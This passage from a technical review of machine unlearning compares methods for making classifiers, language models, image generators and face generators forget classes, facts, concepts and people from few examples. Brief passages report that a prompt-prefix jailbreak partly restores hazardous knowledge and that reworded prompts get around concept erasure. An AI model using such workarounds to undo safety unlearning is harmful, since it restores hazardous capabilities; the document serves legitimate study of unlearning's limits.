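The damping rule stays the same. LFSSD forgot the rocket class completely at every tested $\alpha$ from 5 to 25, and kept accuracy on the other classes between 74.7% and 76.1%. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on the other classes fell to 16.9%, and at $\alpha = 50$ the network still recognized 71.9% of rockets. The threshold therefore doesn't need to be exact, provided that the importance ratio is accurate.

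### Why five images give a misleading ratio

Suppose a weight has a squared gradient of $v$ on one in every hundred images of a class and zero on the rest. Its average over the whole class is $0.01v$. A sample of five images contains none of the relevant ones 95% of the time, so the weight scores zero. In the other 5% of cases, its score is at least $v/5$, which is 20 times the true average. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so a small sample can produce many errors of both kinds. SSD then misses some of the weights it should damp and damps others unnecessarily.

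The denominator makes the second error worse. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out that many weights have a training-set importance close to zero. Dividing by such a small number turns a modest error in the forget score into a very large ratio. They suspect that this is the main cause of the damage SSD does to models.

They also tested the methods with a single poisoned image, using Goel and colleagues' white-patch fault. Without treatment, the networks classified patched images correctly 18.2% as often as networks retrained without poison. SSD left this figure unchanged. LFSSD raised it to 60.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.9 points. A modified version, which avoids extreme ratios by using the length of the output instead of its square, reached 68.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points.

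SSD's published code introduces another error when it computes importance. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that it averages the gradients over a batch of images before squaring them, whereas the formula squares each image's gradient first. Gradients with opposite signs cancel within a batch, so the score depends on the batch size. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, the squared average over $B$ images is about $B$ times too small. If a forget set of five images is processed as one batch and the training set in batches of 256, the ratio for a weight with no special connection to the class would be about 256/5, or 51, far above the usual thresholds.

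### Selecting by rank

UnAct, the method that Muizz and colleagues propose, edits whole internal features instead of individual weights. In ResNet-18 these are the 512 channels of the last block of layers, whose average outputs feed directly into the final classification layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run the forget images through the network and record each channel's average output as its score.
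2. Select the channels whose scores are at or above a chosen percentile $p$.
3. Multiply the weights leading into and out of those channels by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.
4. Score the altered network again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

This requires no labels, gradients or retained images. A weakened channel scores lower in the next round, so later rounds mostly select new channels.

For CIFAR-10 the researchers chose $p = 99$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 20 rounds. At the 99th percentile, each round selects 6 of the 512 channels unless scores tie, so 20 rounds can alter at most 120 channels, or 23%. This limit is the same for one image or 5,000, although with a small sample the wrong channels may rank highest. SSD has no such limit, because any number of weights can exceed its threshold.

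The limit controls the size of the edit, and a large enough edit still harms the classifier. Selecting the top half of the channels for 20 rounds ruined a classifier trained on CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped under 20 broad labels.

Rank selection had an earlier use in SSD itself. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, set $\alpha$ from a percentile of the importance ratios:

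$$p = 100 - \log\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|F|}{|D|}\right)$$

This rule damps more weights as the forget set grows. If the logarithm is natural, it damps about 2.4% of the weights for a class of 5,000 images out of 50,000, but only 0.01% for five images. That may suit forgetting five particular images, but it is too little when they represent a whole class. *Potion* reports that the rule fails when the full extent of the forget set is unknown. Muizz and colleagues cite this version of SSD but did not test it.

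One weakness of UnAct's score is that it measures only how strongly a channel responds to the forget images, not how strongly it responds to other images. On CIFAR-10, the top quarter of channels carried 83.7% of the total activity for the forgotten class and 19.1% of the activity for the other classes. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.0% and 25.2%. More classes share the same 512 channels on CIFAR-100, so weakening a channel does more damage to the other classes.

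The score also had to change for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Its internal units add their outputs to a shared stream instead of feeding the classification layer directly, so a strongly active unit may contribute little to the class. Weakening units chosen by activity left the model's ability to recognize the class almost intact. Muizz and colleagues instead scored each unit by its direct contribution to the class's logit, the raw number the classifier computes for each class before picking the class with the highest. The method infers the class to forget from the forget images.

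### The comparison with few images

Muizz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. They removed five classes from each dataset, one at a time, and averaged the results. They measured the distance to a retrained reference as

$$\Delta = |A_r - A_r^{ref}| + |A_f - A_f^{ref}|$$

where $A_r$ is test accuracy on the retained classes and $A_f$ is test accuracy on the forgotten one, both in percentage points. Before unlearning, $\Delta$ was 93.7 on CIFAR-10, nearly all of it because the model still recognized the class it was supposed to forget.

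The researchers chose each method's settings with the whole class available, picking those that gave the lowest average $\Delta$ on the same test images they used for the final results. They kept those settings when they reduced the number of forget images. SSD and LFSSD always had importance scores from the full training set, which UnAct never used. The table gives $\Delta$, where lower is better.

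| Forget images | CIFAR-10: SSD | CIFAR-10: LFSSD | CIFAR-10: UnAct | CIFAR-100: SSD | CIFAR-100: LFSSD | CIFAR-100: UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.85 | 84.34 | 1.72 | 33.79 | 18.97 | 12.19 |
| 5 | 89.85 | 67.07 | 0.21 | 46.14 | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| 25 | 85.35 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 27.77 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 33.76 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 17.10 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| Whole class | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.14 |

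With the whole class available, all three methods come close to the reference, but with five CIFAR-10 images only UnAct does. A $\Delta$ near 90 can mean that a method barely changed the network or that it ruined accuracy on every class. SSD and LFSSD did both, depending on which class was being forgotten. With one CIFAR-10 image, LFSSD's average accuracy on the retained classes was 11.3%, about what guessing would give. Across all datasets and sample sizes, UnAct's accuracy on retained classes with ResNet-18 was never more than 2.45 points below the reference.

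On CIFAR-100, LFSSD is closer to the reference than UnAct from five images onward. It also overtakes UnAct at 25 images on CIFAR-20 and at 100 on CIFAR-10. LFSSD is therefore the better choice in some few-shot cases for an owner who has stored the training-set importance scores.

SSD's poor results could partly come from keeping a threshold chosen for thousands of images. To check this, Muizz and colleagues chose the best threshold $\alpha$ between 5 and 50 for each sample size, using the retrained reference as a guide. With five images, SSD's $\Delta$ was still 87.5, 64.6 and 46.1 on the three datasets. But the best value on CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 was 50, the top of the range, so a higher threshold might have done better. The search also kept SSD's original batch sizes of 256 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-20. With five images, batch averaging alone could raise the ratio for an irrelevant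 weight to about 51 on CIFAR-10 and 102 on CIFAR-20, above any threshold in the search. The experiment therefore shows that SSD fails with five images as normally run, but leaves open whether another use of an importance ratio could work.

Each ResNet-18 result also comes from a single training seed. Lanyon and colleagues trained the same architecture 75 times with different seeds and applied SSD, but not UnAct, to each network. SSD's accuracy on the retained classes had an average variance of 120 between training runs, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11 points. Variation between seeds cannot easily explain the gap between 0.21 and 90, but differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

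### Where UnAct does worse

On ViT-B/16 with the whole class available, UnAct lowered accuracy on the retained classes to 91.9%, compared with 98.5% for the reference, and the network still recognized 5.0% of the forgotten images. Its $\Delta$ was 11.5 with the whole class and 12.6 with five images. SSD did worse on average, with a $\Delta$ of 33.7, mostly because it cut one network's accuracy on the retained classes to 9.6%. UnAct came closer to the reference on three of the five classes, and SSD on the other two.

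In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another. Muizz and colleagues removed five classes in sequence from the same ResNet-18, in five different orders. The table shows average accuracy after the fifth request.

| | SSD, forgotten classes, % | SSD, retained classes, % | UnAct, forgotten classes, % | UnAct, retained classes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1 | 95.3 | 0.3 | 96.6 |
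| CIFAR-20 | 62.1 | 85.7 | 1.2 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 77.1 | 0.5 | 70.8 |

SSD's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes was 0% after one request, 47.7% after two and 63.3% after three, which is about what it would average if only one of the requested classes stayed forgotten each time. UnAct kept all the classes forgotten, but on CIFAR-20 its accuracy on the retained classes began to fall after the third request, and in the worst order it ended at 59.6%. SSD was clearly better on CIFAR-100, where it changed 0.23% of the weights per request, compared with 2.18% for UnAct, so damage accumulated more slowly. Both methods failed when a single request covered all five classes.

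UnAct's speed depends on the number of rounds. A one-round version removed a CIFAR-10 class in 0.58 seconds, with a $\Delta$ of 0.15. SSD took 1.91 seconds, not counting the time to compute its training-set scores. The 20-round version of UnAct in the main results took 18 seconds and improved $\Delta$ only to 0.08.

### Switching off one output

Muizz and colleagues also tested their metric with a baseline that does no unlearning inside the network. It changes only the forgotten class's part of the final layer, setting the weights to zero and giving the logit a large negative offset so that the classifier can never choose that class.

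This logit mask had a $\Delta$ of 0.09 on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, which is about as good as any method's results with the whole class available. Given five images, UnAct had a $\Delta$ of 0.21, 0.77 and 1.37, so the mask did better on all three datasets without using any images. The mask needs only the class's label, which the owner could find by running the classifier on the five examples.

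The mask works because each target here exactly matches one of the classifier's labels. It couldn't correct the crossed 7s, where the owner wants to change the response to some 7s and keep the label. The main experiments with UnAct don't include a target of that kind either, so they test whether a method can work from few images, but not the harder problem of determining how far the target extends.

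The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the features just before the final layer, to identify images of the forgotten class. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image of that class above a random image of another class. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.98 after every unlearning method, but it also scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on models retrained without the class, because features learned from other classes are enough to separate it. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a method left something behind, and it can't be used to rank the methods.

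Comparing individual predictions was more informative, because two models can both have zero accuracy on a class and still make quite different mistakes, which $\Delta$ doesn't measure. On CIFAR-10, SSD and the logit mask gave 65.5% and 62.4% of the forgotten images the same label as the retrained model did. UnAct matched the retrained model on only 31.4%, although its $\Delta$ was the lowest of all.

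Muizz and colleagues therefore treat a low $\Delta$ as showing only that the model no longer predicts the class and has kept its accuracy on the others. It does not show that the class has been removed, and in their tests a few steps of further training restored much of the model's ability to predict it.

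## Removing facts, concepts and faces from generative models with few examples

Switching off one output was enough to stop a classifier from predicting a class, but language models and image generators have no separate output for each fact, artist or person. Information about a target is spread over weights that the model also uses for everything else, so the method has to locate the relevant weights from a few examples.

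### Facts as entries in a lookup table

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as an entry they can overwrite. The idea comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by rewriting a few weight matrices.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block. The block's last weight matrix $W$ turns a list of activations $k$ into an output $m = Wk$, which the layer adds to its running representation of the text. Knowledge-editing methods treat $k$ as a key and $m$ as the value stored under it. The key for "Paris" might produce a value that makes "France" a likely answer to a question about which country the city is in. Changing $W$ so that the key leads to a different value should leave the model unable to give that answer.

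Let the columns of $K_f$ and $M_f$ be the keys and values of the facts to forget, and those of $K_0$ and $M_0$ the keys and values of general knowledge. $M_n$ is a neutral value, the representation of the marker that ends a text. The new matrix $\tilde W$ should minimize

$$\|M_f^\top \tilde W K_f\|^2 + \|\tilde W K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\tilde W K_0 - M_0\|^2$$

The first term pushes the new values for the forgotten keys to be orthogonal to the old ones. The second pulls them toward the neutral value, and the third keeps general knowledge unchanged.

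ZeroUnlearn makes the first term exactly zero. It multiplies the old matrix from the left, $\tilde W = DW$, so that the edit acts on the layer's outputs. A singular value decomposition, $M_f^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, gives a matrix $V$ whose columns span all the directions that the forgotten values use. The projector

$$P = I - VV^\top$$

deletes those directions from any vector. If $D$ has the form $P\tilde D$, then $M_f^\top D = 0$ whatever $\tilde D$ is. The remaining two terms, plus a penalty on large changes to $W$, form a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

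$$D = P(A + W)W^\top\left[W(B + I)W^\top\right]^{-1}$$

$$A = M_nK_f^\top + M_0K_0^\top, \qquad B = K_fK_f^\top + K_0K_0^\top$$

The method applies this formula to three layers in turn, without training steps. Editing ten facts takes about two and a half minutes, most of it spent computing keys and values.

Without the forget term, the formula reduces to $D = P$, because $M_0 = WK_0$ makes the bracket cancel. In practice, projection alone also accounts for much of the reduction in original answers. On one set of questions, the language model Qwen-3-4B gave the original answer 30.6% of the time before unlearning, 25.6% with the projector but no neutral target, and 25.4% with both. The neutral target helped more on two Llama models, lowering the rate by a further two to three percentage points. Its content hardly matters, since "Hello." worked about as well as the end-of-text marker.

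### What the projector removes

With $n$ examples, $M_f$ has at most $n$ independent columns, so the projector removes at most $n$ of the $d$ dimensions of the layer's output. Suppose $d$ is 3 and the only forgotten value points along $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so the projector removes one dimension and leaves two. An unrelated input produces the output $(1, 2, 3)$. Its component along $v$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$, and subtracting $2.2v$ leaves $(-0.32, 0.24, 3)$.

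In Llama-3.2-3B, where $d$ is 3,072, fifty examples remove at most 50 dimensions, or 1.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the edit barely affects the rest of the model, but counting dimensions understates the risk. The projector acts on every output of the layer, including the unrelated one in the example, and no choice of $\tilde D$ can restore what it deletes. If many facts share certain directions, even a few examples will remove something that the other facts depend on.

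The results by sample size are consistent with this concern. On the MCF dataset of factual statements, Llama-3.2's accuracy on neighboring facts was 20.6% after forgetting 10 facts, 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000. Most of the loss came before the projector had removed 2% of the dimensions. Results with 10 facts varied a lot between runs, however.

The projector also removes less than the algebra suggests. It removes directions only from the output of the edited layers, and other layers can still add those directions to the running representation. The first term involves only three matrices, so even when it is exactly zero, the model may still be able to produce the answer through other layers.

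Another problem is that the keys don't depend on the relation being edited. The published algorithm takes each key from the last token of the subject's name, averaged over random text placed before it. An edit meant to remove the fact that Paris is in France therefore changes the key-value entry for Paris in general, and could also disturb the model's knowledge of the city's population or mayor. MCF's neighborhood questions are about other subjects, so they would not detect this.

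Lin and colleagues use few examples only for forgetting. They describe a setting in which only the forget set is available, but they build $K_0$ and $M_0$ from 100,000 entries of general knowledge drawn from encyclopedia text. Although that text is public, the entries are still a large retain set.

### Fifty facts and a thousand

The few-shot experiments remove 50 randomly chosen facts and repeat this with ten random seeds. The table gives average results for Qwen-3-4B on MCF and on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. "Reworded" means paraphrases of the forgotten questions, and "neighbors" means related facts the model should keep. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are earlier knowledge-editing methods.

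| | MCF forgotten, % ↓ | MCF reworded, % ↓ | MCF neighbors, % ↑ | ZsRE forgotten, % ↓ | ZsRE reworded, % ↓ | ZsRE neighbors, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 27.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 27.3 |

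The paper defines the forgotten score, which it calls efficacy, as the average probability of the original answer, but the MCF figures look like a count of correct answers. With ten forgotten facts, the paper reports a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3.0, which is exactly what one correct answer in ten runs would give. If so, a score of zero means that the original answer is no longer the model's top-ranked answer, though it could still rank second.

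Qwen-3's starting scores were also low. It answered only about 7 of every 50 MCF questions correctly before unlearning, so it did not know most of the "forgotten" facts. AlphaEdit left three correct answers over all ten runs, and ZeroUnlearn left none. ZeroUnlearn lost 3.1 more points than AlphaEdit on neighboring facts to remove those three, which looks like a poor trade. It did better on ZsRE, where it lowered the score by 5.3 points, compared with AlphaEdit's 2.1, and hardly affected neighboring facts, though the model still kept more than four fifths of its original score.

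ZeroUnlearn mostly preserved the models' general ability. Qwen-3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 11 after ZeroUnlearn but rose to over 1,000 after gradient ascent. On RWKU's questions about famous people, ZeroUnlearn lowered Llama-3.2's score from about 39% to between 34% and 36%, depending on the difficulty level. The score was 36% to 38% after NPO was applied to all the weights, but runs varied by several points, so the difference between the two methods is unclear.

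With 1,000 examples, the projector could delete a third of Llama-3.2's output dimensions. Lin and colleagues therefore switch to ZeroUnlearn-GD, which adds a correction to $W$ instead of multiplying it. The method finds this correction by gradient descent, because an exact solution would require inverting a matrix with $d^2$ rows, over nine million for Llama-3.2. Its projector acts on the keys and blocks any correction that would change the values of the general entries. Later methods apply the same kind of projection to gradients.

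On MCF, it lowered Llama-3.2's accuracy on the forgotten facts from 22.1% to zero. Accuracy also fell from 19.6% to 5.1% on the reworded questions and from 20.6% to 12.4% on the neighboring ones. On ZsRE, accuracy on the forgotten facts fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%, and accuracy on their neighbors fell from 29.6% to the same 25.3%. AlphaEdit again removed less of the targeted knowledge but did less damage to neighboring facts, with MCF accuracy of 1.4% on the forgotten facts and 15.7% on their neighbors.

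### Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model

A text-to-image diffusion model has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network, often a U-Net, starts from random noise and removes it step by step with those vectors as a guide. During training, the denoiser has to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ that someone added to a picture $x$ with the caption $y$:

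$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x, t, c_\theta(y))\right\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, $\varepsilon_\theta$ the denoiser and $c_\theta$ the text encoder.

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, took four real pictures of a concept and raised this loss by updating only the text encoder's feed-forward blocks and final attention layer. This is gradient ascent, with the same unbounded loss that ruins language models, and the only protection is stopping early. Training lasted four passes over the pictures for proper nouns and five for common nouns, which is eight and ten steps at two pictures per step.

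Erasing Van Gogh's style took 7 to 8 seconds. The three comparison methods, which alter the denoiser, took between 10 minutes and 2.5 hours.

The method doesn't need a replacement concept. It changes the encoder slightly, which shifts the prompt's vectors a short distance, so they tend to represent something similar. After erasure, a prompt for the Eiffel Tower produced a different tower, Snoopy became a dog, and Grumpy Cat became an ordinary cat. Other methods either need a replacement concept or may produce something unrelated to the prompt.

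The evidence is mostly a small set of sample pictures. Fuchi and Takagi also report CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, the score for that prompt fell from 0.256 to 0.212, and the score for Tokyo Tower fell from 0.283 to 0.262. ESD, a rival method, lowered the Eiffel Tower score to 0.111, but its images had nothing to do with towers, and the Tokyo Tower score fell to 0.177. Fuchi and Takagi argue, reasonably, that a lower score on the erased concept isn't necessarily better. The right comparison would be with a model retrained without the concept, which they did not have the resources to train.

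The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the method has trouble with abstract or entangled concepts, such as "church" and "freedom". Later work on text encoders suggests a reason. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) first tried scrambling the output of the encoder's first block. This cut the share of unsafe images on a set of risky prompts from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Early layers hold features that many concepts share, and the meaning of a whole phrase forms only in the last layers.

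HiRM changes the weights of the text encoder's first block but measures the loss at the final block, pulling the unwanted concept's representation there toward a random direction or a broader category. It is related to RMU and trains on prompts, without images. The edited encoder also works in the newer image model Flux without further training. However, an edit to the encoder alone is easy to reverse. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Fuchi and Takagi used, takes its text encoder from a public OpenAI release, so anyone with the model's files can restore the original.

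### Where erasure stood in 2026

*Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It left out the four-picture method but included the three methods that one had been compared with, ESD, UCE and SPM. One experiment erased five kinds of object at once and kept five others. An image classifier then checked whether the generated pictures still showed the requested object. The first row averages the original model's results for each object.

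| | Erased objects recognized, % ↓ | Kept objects recognized, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| MACE | 58.5 | 78.2 |
| SPM | 37.0 | 76.5 |
| ESD | 26.6 | 72.2 |
| SalUn | 22.3 | 77.4 |
| UCE | 5.5 | 71.9 |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7 | 52.4 |
| Forget-It-All | 2.1 | 76.7 |

Forget-It-All has the best balance, but every method in the table lowered recognition of the kept objects by at least 16 points. Some of the baselines may have been run with poor settings. MACE did worst, even though it was designed to erase many concepts at once.

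Forget-It-All needs no example pictures. It generates images from pairs of prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", and finds the connections in the network that respond more strongly to the first. It then removes the connections specific to the unwanted concepts, fewer than 0.3% of the total, and spares those that respond to most of the concepts on the list. When it had to remove all ten objects, the classifier recognized 1.9% of the objects overall and none of the churches.

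So example pictures are unnecessary when a word already identifies the target, but the word doesn't specify everything the target includes. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found that users could get around erasure by asking for a broader or narrower category, using a similar prompt, or combining the target with other attributes. They also found that erasure affected neighboring concepts, so the same erasure could miss parts of the target while altering concepts outside it.

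### A face from one photograph

An image model can't link most people's names to their faces, so a photograph may be the only way to specify whom to remove. In 2024, Seo and colleagues introduced the task of removing a person from a face generator using a single picture, along with a method for it called GUIDE.

The generator, EG3D, produces a face from a latent code, a list of numbers that describes it. A separate network works backward from a photograph to its code, $w_u$. GUIDE compares this with the code of the average face, $\bar w$, and chooses a surrogate on the opposite side:

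$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar w}{\|w_u - \bar w\|}$$

The constant $d$ is usually 30. GUIDE then trains the generator so that the person's code produces the surrogate's face. Its loss compares internal features, overall appearance and the output of a face-recognition network. A retain loss penalizes changes to other, randomly chosen faces.

A single photograph gives only one code, $w_u$, but other pictures of the same person have slightly different codes. GUIDE therefore also trains on codes near $w_u$, shifting the surrogate by each code's offset from $w_u$. The size of this neighborhood is a guess about how widely one person's codes spread.

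Testing the guess requires other photographs of the same person. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LEGATO*, using celebrity photos from outside the generator's training set. They used a face-recognition network to compare faces generated from the same code before and after unlearning. Identical faces score 1, and faces of unrelated people score near 0. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between images from the original and unlearned generators. A low value means that other faces changed little.

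| | Supplied photo ↓ | Other photos of the person ↓ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.02 | 0.23 | 7.44 |
| Simple adapters | −0.01 | 0.16 | 7.08 |
| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.18 | 6.09 |

Every method almost completely replaced the face in the supplied photo but left some resemblance in the other photos. Scoring only the supplied photo would have missed that resemblance.

LEGATO uses GUIDE's surrogate but freezes the generator and trains small added modules, with 1.5 million weights instead of 28 million. Each module changes the image features in four small steps,

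$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \Delta t\, f(h_t, t)$$

with an extra loss that discourages abrupt changes of direction between steps. The simple adapters in the table have the same number of weights but no such steps. They forgot slightly more than LEGATO, so the gradual steps seem to help other faces rather than the forgetting.

Differences of a few hundredths in these scores mean little. When Chen and colleagues varied the width of LEGATO's modules, the score on other photos went from 0.16 to 0.25, 0.18 and 0.16. The score stayed at 0.18 for every step size $\Delta t$ from 0.1 to 0.6, although they present the step size as a control for how strongly the model forgets. The choice of surrogate had a clearer effect. For one celebrity, GUIDE scored 0.41 on other photos when it mapped the face to the plain average ($d = 0$), compared with 0.29 at $d = 30$.

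### Many faces

With three people to forget, GUIDE's score on other photos rose to 0.47, and LEGATO's was 0.20. Chen and colleagues' proof that LEGATO can forget several people without interference assumes that each person occupies a separate region of the model's internal space and that unlearning changes nothing outside the forgotten regions. The second assumption includes most of what the proof should establish, so the measurements are better evidence, but they cover no more than three people.

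*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) went further and reported detailed results for up to 50 people. It trains a small network to choose a different surrogate for each person, with internal features that resemble the original's but a face that does not. A penalty then discourages changes to weights that matter for nearby faces. It measures each weight's importance by the average squared gradient, as SSD does. Taken literally, the formula would give every weight an importance of zero, because it measures the gradient where the new generator still matches the old one exactly. The code presumably does something else, since removing the penalty visibly changed glasses, hair and wrinkles on the retained faces.

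The table shows face similarity before and after unlearning. The retained faces come from FFHQ, the generator's training set, and would score 1 if they had not changed.

| People to forget | GUIDE, forgotten ↓ | SUGAR, forgotten ↓ | GUIDE, retained ↑ | SUGAR, retained ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
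| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

GUIDE forgets more by this measure, but after unlearning 50 people, it has also replaced everyone else's face. SUGAR keeps much more of the retained faces, though "up to a 700% improvement" is generous because it averages the relative gains over the five FFHQ runs. The last run dominates that average, since GUIDE's score there is almost zero. In the other four, SUGAR's score is 1.7 to 3.9 times GUIDE's.

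The two papers also report conflicting results for GUIDE. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it made the model forget a single face almost perfectly but did worse with more people, while Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups evidently ran GUIDE differently, so their numbers for LEGATO and SUGAR aren't comparable either.

With 50 people forgotten, SUGAR's retained faces score 0.36 and its forgotten ones 0.24, a narrow gap for a method meant to change only the forgotten faces. People saw a larger difference when Nguyen and colleagues asked 60 participants to match original photos of 20 forgotten and 20 retained people to generated faces. For forgotten people, 80% to 100% of participants failed to find the match with both SUGAR and GUIDE. For retained people, they succeeded 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. GUIDE's rate is far below the 20% expected from picking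 at random among the five options, so participants could probably answer that none of the faces matched.

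## How many examples are enough for a language model

A face generator can forget a person, though imperfectly, using one photograph. Language-model benchmarks provide far more material, and the usual forget set for WMDP's biology questions has 600 articles. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning with a random 5% of the articles worked about as well as using all of them, which they call the coreset effect.

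Few-shot unlearning is usually harder than unlearning from a random 5% of a curated collection, which covers roughly the same subjects as the whole. A few bad answers that someone has noticed may all concern one narrow topic. Even the small random subsets contain several whole articles, with 30 at 5% and six at 1%.

### Thirty articles instead of six hundred

Pal and colleagues ran RMU and NPO on WMDP and MUSE with random subsets of 1%, 5% and 10%, drawing each subset five times. For WMDP they report unlearning effectiveness, which is 100 minus the accuracy on hazardous questions, so a model that guesses at random scores 75. The model was Zephyr-7B.

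| Share of forget set | RMU, biology | MMLU | NPO, biology | MMLU | RMU, cybersecurity | MMLU | NPO, cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 72.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 54.1 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| 10% | 72.4 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| All | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 52.2 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 68.2 | 56.8 |

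With RMU on biology, 5% of the articles gave slightly more forgetting than the full set and slightly lower general knowledge. Effectiveness had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across five draws of the subset, so the subset did about as well as the full set. RMU also worked with 1% of the articles, though it needed more than 70 epochs. NPO needed about 5%.

On WMDP, the smaller subsets needed more epochs. RMU ran for one epoch on the full set, 10 on the 10% subset, 20 on the 5% subset and 100 on the 1% subset, so it processed 600 articles each time, counting repeats. Using a coreset therefore reduces the work of collecting data but not the amount of computation.

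Results on MUSE were less consistent. On the Harry Potter books, a model unlearned using RMU with 5% of the data reproduced as little of the text as one unlearned with all of it, and its utility was higher (54.6 compared with 40.3). On the news articles, the outcome depended heavily on which 5% of the data was drawn. RMU's KnowMem averaged 13.0, with a standard deviation of 17.2.

NPO failed on one measure, PrivLeak, in the news task. With 10% of the articles, its score was −99.6, compared with −98.7 before unlearning, so an outsider could still easily detect that the articles had been in the training data. But NPO made only 5 passes over this subset, compared with 10 over the full set, so it processed one twentieth as many articles, counting repeats. It may therefore have failed because it had too little training rather than too few articles.

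### Why choosing carefully barely helps

Pal and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing the subset:

- **GraNd** picks texts that produce large gradients during unlearning.
- **Moderate** groups texts by their internal representations and picks those at a typical distance from the center of their group.
- **Min-K% Prob** picks texts that the model seems to have memorized most strongly.

With RMU on 5% of the biology articles, the three selection methods scored 72.6, 73.8 and 69.5 for effectiveness, compared with 72.0 for random choice. The benefit was clearest with NPO on biology, where all three kept MMLU between 55.7 and 56.6, compared with 54.1 for random choice. There was little room to improve forgetting, because random choice was already within three points of the score expected from guessing.

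Another reason is that the articles share much of their vocabulary. Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to mark the words related to chemistry, biology or disease, then deleted everything else. Training on the remaining words for 300 epochs produced most of the forgetting that training on the complete articles did. Even a random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of the keywords in the full set.

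The models unlearned from small subsets also resembled the full-set models in other ways. Effectiveness stayed roughly constant along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. A jailbreak that searches for a prompt prefix lowered effectiveness from 69.5 to 47.7 for the full-set model and from 72.0 to 51.3 for the 5% model.

Pal and colleagues took models unlearned with NPO and fine-tuned them on up to 600 school math problems or news items, neither of which teaches hazardous biology. In some cases, most clearly with the math problems, the small-subset models recovered the hazardous knowledge sooner and more fully than the full-set models. The researchers suggest that the new data outweighs the forget set when the forget set is smaller. That explanation is uncertain, because the small-subset models had taken as many unlearning steps as the full-set ones.

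### Incomplete and rewritten examples

A forget set can also be poor because its texts are incomplete or have been rewritten by a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, masked random tokens in the forget texts or had the original model rewrite them. Some rewrites also carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. The KGW watermark makes certain tokens more likely at each step, while SynthID chooses each token through a knockout tournament scored with a secret key.

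The table shows results for RMU on WMDP biology, this time as accuracy on the hazardous questions.

| Forget texts | WMDP, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original texts | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8 | 56.3 |
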